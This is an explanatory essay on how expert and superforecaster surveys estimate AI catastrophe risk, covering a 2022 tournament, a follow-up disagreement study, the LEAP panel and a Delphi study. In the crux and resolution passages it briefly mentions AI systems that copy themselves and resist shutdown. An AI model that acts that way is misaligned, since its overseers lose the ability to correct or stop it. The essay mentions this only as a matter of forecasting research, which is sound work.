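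Statistical inference also came up in outside reviews. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two on the tournament's working paper: *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later used an AI model, Claude 4.5, to compare the working paper with the 2025 journal version. According to Claude's comparison, some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the researchers had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for further statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or Claude might be wrong, or that the suggested changes might not have been warranted.

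### Why good reciprocal scorers were less worried

In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted others' answers more accurately, gave lower estimates of extinction from AI and from other causes. If reciprocal scores measure forecasting skill, this is a reason to prefer the low estimates. There is some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores also do better on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts about 2100.

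Familiarity may explain part of the pattern. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, which gave them an advantage unrelated to AI.

Another part may be automatic, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose everyone predicts that both groups' medians will be halfway between their own estimate and 2%. Someone who believes 0.2% will predict 1.1%, and someone who believes 20% will predict 11%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the first person is much more accurate, although both used the same crude method. If both medians had been 15%, the second person would have been more accurate.

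The journal version of the results fits this explanation. Karger and colleagues report in it that the people most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how worried others were about the long-range risk. They see this as a sign that people look for evidence confirming their views when they no longer risk an embarrassing result, and note that the same people made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. That may be right, but a person with an unusual and correct view of the long-range risk could also overestimate how many people shared it. The scores measure how well each person predicted the group's answer, and whether that answer is correct is in dispute.

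In their 2022 proposal for such tournaments, Karger and colleagues advised treating measures of this kind "warily, as imperfect proxies". They would trust only measures that reduced noise or bias, or helped predict things researchers can check.

### Seven earlier estimates in the notes

The organisers gave participants background notes with each question. The notes on AI risk included seven earlier estimates: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Participants could read these before giving their first answer, so the estimates may have influenced even the answers given privately in the first stage.

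People disagree about whether anchoring raised or lowered the estimates. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the experts were subconsciously afraid to stray far from 5%, and that superforecasters were better at resisting such an anchor. If so, the experts' true median may be below 3%. One participant, who had put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others took the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, and Carlsmith's similar estimate, as the most pessimistic respectable view and didn't want to seem crazier than that. In that case some of the highest estimates should be higher, which might not change the median.

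Everyone saw the notes, so the notes can't easily explain the gap between the groups. The superforecasters' 0.38% is less than a tenth of the figure that appeared four times. The experts' 3% isn't clear evidence of anchoring either, because Ord and Carlsmith were estimating existential catastrophe, which includes futures where people survive but lose control. An expert who found 5% reasonable for that could sensibly give a slightly lower estimate for extinction alone.

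The two theories predict different patterns in the individual answers. An anchor at 5% should produce a cluster around 5%, while a ceiling at 10% should produce a cluster at or just below 10% and very few answers between 10% and 20%. Some clustering would occur under either theory because people favour round numbers. Organisers of a repeat tournament could give the list to a random half of the participants, or give one half a list without the high estimates.

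One participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had borrowed Carlsmith's chain of steps and filled in their own probabilities.

### Who joined and who stayed

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has worked on risks from AI for years, so its members may be more worried than other experts. As a hypothetical example, if 80% of the experts who had attended a meetup put the chance of extinction from AI above 3%, and 30% of the other experts did, then 51% of all the experts would be above 3% and the median would be just over 3%. If only 9% of the experts had attended a meetup, about 35% would be above 3%, and the median would be lower.

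The invented percentages don't show that the sample was biased. People who study existential risk professionally are likely to meet effective altruists at work, so a sample with few effective altruists might leave out much of the relevant expertise. But we can't treat the experts' median as the view of AI researchers in general.

About 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement pointed out that spending months on forecasts is normal for a superforecaster but a strange choice for an academic, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas and therefore more receptive to arguments about extinction. The reader suggested giving everyone a personality test and recruiting a third group, such as academics who work on unrelated subjects.

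Participants also questioned how well the organisers had chosen the superforecasters. One said he seemed to have been counted as a superforecaster although he wasn't one. Others remembered teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, or who predicted that fewer than 100 people would ever be born in the future. A few absurd answers barely change a median, but it can be distorted if many people carelessly enter a plausible-looking 0.1%.

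### Why the discussion changed few minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the first report on the tournament, found "minimal convergence" between the groups. Participants partly blamed the format. They had to discuss existential risks through written comments, in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people. One participant said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning and had to rely on his notes. Another had wanted to set up calls to find out what people were assuming.

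The organisers also divided participants' attention by asking each person to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraging them to look at more. One superforecaster would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might overtake people. He thought many of his colleagues saw recent progress as more of the hype that had often disappointed before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality. He recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causes, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable.

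Attrition may have contributed, because people who leave a long argument may be more flexible than those who stay. One participant thought it did, but considered other causes more important, including people being stubborn out of loyalty to their team.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also considering a dozen other questions. The institute tested this idea in its next project.

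### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about extinction from AI and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the wider effective altruism community. This time the two groups discussed only AI, over eight weeks, and could talk by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

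Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to politicians and the public paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Some movement towards the middle was likely anyway, because the institute had chosen people for their extreme views, and people who give extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again.

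Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the gap. People who disagree this strongly are probably among the hardest to persuade, so the result doesn't show that discussion never works.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said such a demonstration would persuade them more than theory did, and concerned participants said its absence would reassure them. But the researchers expected that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

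There is a mathematical reason why cruxes rarely close more of the gap between people's estimates. A person's estimates for the two possible answers, weighted by the chance of each, must average out to their present estimate. For example, a concerned participant at 25% might give an event a 20% chance, and expect to drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. A sceptic at 1% might also give the event a 20% chance but not change their mind either way. The gap between them would be 5.2 points if the event happened and 28.7 if it didn't, a weighted average of 24, the same as today. People can expect to end up closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

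The two groups agreed much more when the questions covered a longer period and more kinds of harm.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

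The severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The concerned group's estimate was 167 times the sceptics' on the first question but only 1.3 times on the third. Much of the dispute was about when things might go wrong and how completely, and asking about near-total destruction by 2100 made it look largest. Anyone who saw just the first row would think that only one side feared AI. Several sceptics objected to being thought unconcerned, and one said a 1% risk was high.

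The remaining disagreement seems to come from general views about how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that things usually change slowly, while concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, after which large mammals went extinct on most continents. Concerned participants also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than sceptics did. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks personality may play a part too, because the sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, and early readers suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

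Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. This could be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably seen new evidence. But members of a group may also wait for one another to change their minds first.

### A better record on AI progress

By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

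| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but these results are far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

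The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts across all resolved questions. The experts' advantage on AI may partly reflect a tendency to expect fast change. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The climate and AI forecasts came from different experts, so the pattern is only suggestive.

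Individual forecasters in either group also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. But such a record is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because a formula that always predicts no change will be right every time until extinction happens.

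### From progress to catastrophe

The experts' better record on AI progress may give little reason to trust their 3% more. The risk is the chance that very capable AI arrives by 2100 multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. Faster progress than expected mainly affects the first chance, which the sceptics in the 2023 project already put at 90%. Raising it to 100% would increase their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

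Earlier arrival could also raise the second part, since it would leave more years before 2100 for something to go wrong. The sceptics expected AI to take about four centuries to become the main force shaping the future. If they are as wrong about that as the superforecasters were about the Mathematical Olympiad, much of the harm they expect over the next thousand years could fall in this century. That would be a much bigger change, but AI doing well on an exam is not direct evidence that the sceptics' timeline is wrong.

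The institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk across its 38 resolved questions. This doesn't settle the matter either, because most of those questions had nothing to do with AI. Comparing people's accuracy on the four AI questions with their estimates of extinction from AI would be more relevant, but all four surprises were in the same direction, so anyone who expected fast progress would have scored well. Such people probably also worry more about AI, so a positive correlation could appear even if they had no particular skill.

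The questions that resolve first also tend to be biased against people who expected slow progress. A forecast that AI would not reach the gold-medal standard by 2030 was proved wrong in July 2025, but the opposite forecast could not have been proved wrong until 2030.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Questions about harm, such as how often AI systems resist being shut down or how much damage they cause, would test judgement about catastrophe better than questions about ability. They should include some on which the worried forecasters expect more harm than the sceptics do and could turn out to be wrong.

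## Private repeated surveys: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members answer a new survey roughly every month, alone instead of arguing in teams. The institute can follow how the same people's views change over several years. Some of the survey questions are about harm that could happen before 2030.

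### Who answers, and for how much

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, which the institute calls waves. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The institute invited highly cited researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, people who had worked on leading AI models and staff at think tanks, and let them recommend others. Superforecasters and members of the US public answer the same questions for comparison.

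| Group | People | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $167 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83 | 90 minutes |
| US public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

Respondents can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued written reasons.

Of the 4,013 experts on the institute's lists, 280 (about 7%) completed a survey. That is less than half the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, though a monthly survey is a much bigger commitment. Other participants joined by referral.

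About 28% of those who joined had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. The institute corrects for this by weighting the answers. If it adjusted only for effective altruism, each respondent with ties to the movement would count as 14/28, or half a person, and everyone else as 86/72, or about 1.2 people. In practice it also adjusts for age, experience and several other characteristics.

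Weighting made little difference in the first three waves, which covered AI's progress and adoption, but it could matter more for questions about catastrophe. If respondents with ties to effective altruism put the risk at 20% on average and the others put it at 5%, weighting would lower the mean from 9.2% to 7.1%. Weighting can't correct for differences the institute hasn't recorded. If worried economists are more likely to join than unworried ones of the same age and background, the weighted estimate will still be too high.

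### What members see before they answer

For each question, members see some background, past data where they exist, and the rules for deciding the outcome, but not anyone else's forecast. This rules out the cascades that can form in an open vote, but the past data can still act as an anchor. When the institute asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it told respondents that the current figure was 2%. The experts' median forecast was 18%. A later version of the same research put the current figure at about 4%, and nobody knows what the experts would have forecast if they had seen that instead.

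Members can see one another's forecasts once the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the results, so their answers to a repeated question are less independent than their first answers. The institute first repeated a question in Wave 8, in April and May 2026. The question, originally asked the previous summer, was how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

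Both groups had seen nine months of progress in AI, and that alone may have changed their minds. But the institute had published the first answers in November 2025, so some superforecasters may have changed their estimates because they knew the experts' figures were higher. The institute could test this by withholding the results of a few questions until it has asked those questions again.

### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

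The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined, as in the 2022 tournament, as more than 10% of people dying within five years. Respondents considered one world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is a capable assistant, and another where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

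| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the 10% is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament without assuming rapid progress. Some of the difference may come from who took part, since many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism.

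The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, their median estimate for 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, the median share attributed to AI was about 30%. If these medians were one person's answers, other causes would add about five percentage points in either scenario (15 − 10 = 5, and 2/0.3 − 2 = 4.7), so AI would account for nearly all the extra risk under rapid progress.

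The experts estimated the risk in a world where AI progress turns out to be slow, which could be quite different from the risk if someone deliberately slows it. Their estimates therefore don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Progress might be slow because researchers run into a technical obstacle that also makes dangerous systems hard to build for decades. If governments slowed progress by law instead, companies might build those systems as soon as the law changed. Still, many of the experts reasoned that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which would apply in both cases.

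The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. For experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Experts most often expected the event to result from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

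Superforecasters were far less worried than AI experts about catastrophe in 2022, but here they gave the higher estimate. Someone can consistently expect AI to kill 50 people and doubt that it will kill 800 million. Some respondents in Wave 9 thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a much larger one. People who believe this might raise their estimate of the smaller event and lower their estimate of catastrophe for the same reason, so a forecaster's success in predicting the smaller event may be weak evidence of good judgement about catastrophe.

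### Predicting a vote instead of stating a probability

To calculate one overall risk from the Wave 9 figures, we would need to know how likely experts think rapid progress is. The institute seemed to have that number already. In Wave 1 it had described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

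The institute had instead asked what percentage of the panel's members would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate. These are predicted vote shares, not each scenario's chance of winning the vote. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

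A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum showed how far apart the two numbers can be. Take a panel member, Nora, who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to say "rapid" anyway. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The institute scores this kind of answer by squared error, and the average gives the best expected score under that rule, so Nora should answer 36% rather than the 23% she believes. If the institute used absolute error instead, she should answer 20%, because going one point higher would add a point to her error in the 77% of cases where the share turns out to be 20% and remove a point only in the other 23%.

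The same calculation also works backwards from the published figure. The probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% depends on what the respondent expects of the other members.

| Share who say "rapid" if it happens | Share who say "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Respondents may not have done any such calculation. The scenario descriptions took up several pages, and a reader could easily forget the exact question by the end. At least one superforecaster later said he had answered as though the institute wanted a probability. If the researchers who wrote the question could confuse what it asked for with a probability when they reported it, many respondents probably did too. The average of 23% would then mix answers to different questions.

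The public expected less progress than the experts did on most questions, but predicted a larger share of expert votes for "rapid" (26%) than the experts themselves did. Perhaps people who had no idea how experts would vote gave each of the three options closer to a third.

### The institute's defence and correction

The institute's researchers defended the format as a way to score forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The researchers also argued that a group's judgement is more trustworthy than one person's. For example, if a panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, his own view in 2030 will be worthless, but he can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say.

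Neither argument explains why the institute couldn't also ask for the plain probability. It included questions it can't score, such as the one comparing AI with credit cards and electricity. Bob's single answer also mixes his opinion of AI with his opinion of his colleagues. A person who expects half the panel to say "rapid" may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that everyone will recognise it if it happens, or may think that experts vote more or less at random.

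One of the researchers added that the problem had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the white paper's five main findings. This is a fair defence of the white paper, but the question matters more for interpreting the later estimates of catastrophe. The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

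Asking about a majority would have avoided much of this problem. In Wave 8, the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If it had asked Nora for the probability that more than half would say "rapid" in 2030, she would have answered 23%, because she expects a majority to say so only if rapid progress happens. This wording works less well for someone who thinks the majority might be wrong.

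The answers about AGI give another reason not to read the earlier 23% as a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039. The institute's definition of AGI covered only non-physical work, while the rapid scenario for 2030 also included robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. If the 23% were a probability, experts would have thought the rapid scenario slightly more likely by 2030 than AGI by 2039, even though the scenario is harder to achieve. That would be strange, especially as they had become more impressed with AI between the two surveys. Part of the explanation may be that "rapid" could be the best match in 2030 even if the robots had not arrived.

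### Why the vote shares can't be used as weights

A reader might still be tempted to multiply each scenario's share of the vote by its risk of catastrophe and add up the results. To see what goes wrong, ignore the moderate scenario for a moment. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress, the overall risk by 2100 is

(1 − *p*) × 2% + *p* × 10%.

With *p* at 23%, this gives an overall risk of 3.8%. But someone whose probability is 4% or 33% could also predict a vote share of 23%, and the overall risk would then be 2.3% or 4.6%.

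Including the moderate scenario makes the total risk much less certain, because that scenario had the largest share of the vote, 49%, and the main Wave 9 results give a risk only for the other two scenarios. The total would be 3.8% if the risk under moderate progress were 2%, and 7.8% if it were 10%.

Even if the answers were genuine probabilities, multiplying their medians could misstate the experts' median overall risk. Suppose three experts put the chance of rapid progress at 10%, 30% and 80%, and the risk of catastrophe if it happens at 10%, 40% and 1%, respectively. For simplicity, they see no risk otherwise. The medians are 30% and 10%, which multiply to 3%, but the experts' own totals are 1%, 12% and 0.8%, with a median of 1%. The institute would have to ask each expert for the probability of every scenario and the risk in each, then calculate each expert's total before combining them.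 It could also ask for the overall risk directly and check whether the two answers match.

### How slow is "slow"?

Another critic thought even the "slow" scenario assumed too much progress. In it, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can write a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. The critic put the chance of AI reaching this level by then at less than 1 in 1,000. Someone who agreed would still have had to predict that votes would go to "slow", "moderate" or "rapid", because there was no slower option.

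The other worry is framing. If the institute had called this scenario "rapid" and added two slower ones, members might have expected less progress.

One of the white paper's authors replied that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Respondents were told that reasonable people might disagree with the labels, and that progress might be fast in some areas and slow in others. Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long question. The author added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. The reply is a good answer to the objection that the critic had no valid option, but not to the worry about framing. It also shows that two people could choose "slow" while disagreeing about what AI could already do.

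The author said the institute was testing framing effects within the panel and would share what it found. The institute doesn't appear to have published any results yet. A simple test would be to give a random half of the members an extra scenario in which AI hardly improves after 2025.

Events have since weakened the claim that the slow scenario assumed too much progress, at least for research. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and humans still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. By the end of 2026, AI had gone well beyond that in mathematics.

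### One forecast meets an outcome

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In Wave 2, held in August and September 2025, LEAP members estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the others or give substantial help in solving it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

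About a year later, on 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents working under their direction had settled the problem of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that maintain proof-checking software and its library endorsed it the next day.

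The more optimistic forecasters had often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was "close to solving" a prize problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, though another company solved it first. Some pessimists had cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

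Other pessimists gave low numbers because of the prize's rules. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards any money, so these forecasters thought the 2027 and 2030 dates were almost impossible to meet whatever AI achieved. They seem to have been forecasting the award of the prize, which the rules for the LEAP question don't mention. Those rules require credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, and then a majority of five expert mathematicians must agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been produced without AI.

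Whether the Clay Institute has already said enough to resolve the question is debatable. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute called the proof historic but said that checking by computer does not satisfy the prize rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. If the Forecasting Research Institute resolves the question as "yes", the median forecast of 10% for 2027 scores 1.62 on the Brier scale, close to the worst possible score of 2. If the Clay Institute confirms the proof only after 2027, the same forecast scores 0.02, even though the proof is equally correct.

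A similar problem came up just after Wave 9. The median expert had given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered a halt to foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

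### What one resolved question can show

If we count the proofs as a "yes", they don't show that the experts' median of 20% for 2030 was unreasonable, since unlikely events sometimes happen. The two proofs also amount to little more than one surprise, as with the tournament's questions about AI progress.

The outcome is more useful for comparing forecasters. Someone who said 50% gave it five times as high a probability as someone who said 10%. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first by 5 to 1 on questions of this kind, provided that both were forecasting a solution and not an award. This evidence is useful, but the results of a few more questions could easily reverse that preference.

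There are early signs that the panel also underestimated AI progress in other areas. In Wave 8, members forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

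Evidence like this affects the estimates of catastrophe mainly through the chance of rapid progress. If the proofs raise someone's probability of rapid progress from 23% to 50%, the two-scenario formula raises their overall risk by 2100 from 3.8% to 6%. The 2% and 10% risks within the scenarios don't change, because a proof about prime numbers doesn't show how dangerous such an AI would be. The forecasts of smaller disasters are more relevant to that danger, but even they will be slow to settle anything, because an expert who gives such a disaster a 16% chance by 2031 already expects it not to happen by then.

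## Delphi studies and weighting experts by tested accuracy

In a Delphi study, unlike in LEAP, the organiser deliberately shows experts a summary of the group's answers and then asks them the same questions again.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. The organiser sends every expert the same questionnaire, and the experts answer alone, usually giving reasons. Everyone then receives the reasons, without names, and a summary of the answers, such as the median and the range that contains the middle half. The experts can then change their answers. After two or more rounds, the organiser calculates a group answer, even if the experts still disagree.

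*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains the purpose of each part of the procedure. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, since whoever talks most tends to sway a meeting, and how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback keeps out irrelevant conversation. Taking the median of the final answers reduces the pressure to conform, because a dissenter's answer still counts.

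People can still follow the majority shown in the summary, but the organiser also has their first answers, which they gave before seeing it.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to compare 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. Panelists needed either two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance.

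The researchers invited 826 people, drawn from their own database or recommended by other participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or heard about the study through professional networks. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both volunteers and specialists may be more worried than other experts.

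For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" future without extra safeguards and once for a future with "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. This threshold is much lower than in the forecasting studies, where a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people.

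| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a mean probability of at least 10%. With safeguards, the mean was still at least 5% for every risk. The paper describes these probabilities as summaries of what experts believe, but the headline on the study's results page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says the 18 risks "carry" them, as though they had been measured.

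The study doesn't give the chance that at least one of these catastrophes will happen. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be 85%. If all 18 described the same disaster, it would be 10%. The risks clearly overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both of the top two.

The ranking also depended on the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked the panel to choose up to three top concerns, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but it ranked 20th by severity. One reason may be that everyone could choose it as a concern, while only people who claimed expertise in it rated its severity.

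### A catastrophe made of lost salaries

The participants' comments show that they had different events in mind. One pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion in a year without pay, which would count as a catastrophe even if society flourished. Another wrote of a catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year", apparently spreading the $100 billion over five years, and concluded that AI-enabled scams had already passed it. A third asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without AI.

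A few people who interpret a question unusually can greatly change the mean. If 15% of a panel thought the threshold was already certain to be met and answered 100%, and everyone else answered 5%, the mean would be about 19%. That is close to the highest figures in the table, although most of the panel sees little danger.

Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with a forecasting platform's to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose check, because estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing.

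One purpose of a Delphi study is to remove disagreements that come from misread definitions. Comments passed between rounds can reveal these misreadings, but the final average will still combine answers based on different readings unless the organiser rewrites the question.

### What participants saw between rounds

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw histograms of the group's answers, the anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of those comments. The summary probably affected which arguments people thought about. For example, it included the view that AI has no real goals of its own, and one participant wrote a long rebuttal of that line.

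Saeri and colleagues report the final answers but not how much they changed between rounds. Their data are public, so others could calculate this. Their example of feedback on severity comes from the third round only, so participants may have had just one chance to revise their estimates of catastrophe. The form also filled in participants' earlier answers. This saved time but makes unchanged answers hard to interpret, because participants may have reconsidered them carefully or just clicked past them.

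Some participants changed their minds, including one who raised their scores after reading comments that linked severe harms to competition between developers. Others kept their ratings, and one wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. As with the Toronto debate, missing replies could make opinion seem to shift even if nobody changed their mind.

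### Learning or conformity

Answers can move closer together without becoming more accurate, as they did among the students in Zurich who saw one another's guesses. In 1968, Dalkey tested the Delphi method by asking participants, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate facts such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. After they saw the group's median and the range of the middle half of the answers, their answers moved closer together, and the group's median became more accurate more often than not.

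How far the students moved depended on how far their first answers were from both the group's median and the truth. If they had only been conforming, the distance from the truth shouldn't have mattered, because nobody had told them the truth, so some of the movement must have reflected what they knew. In a study of AI catastrophe, the organisers can measure only the distance from the median.

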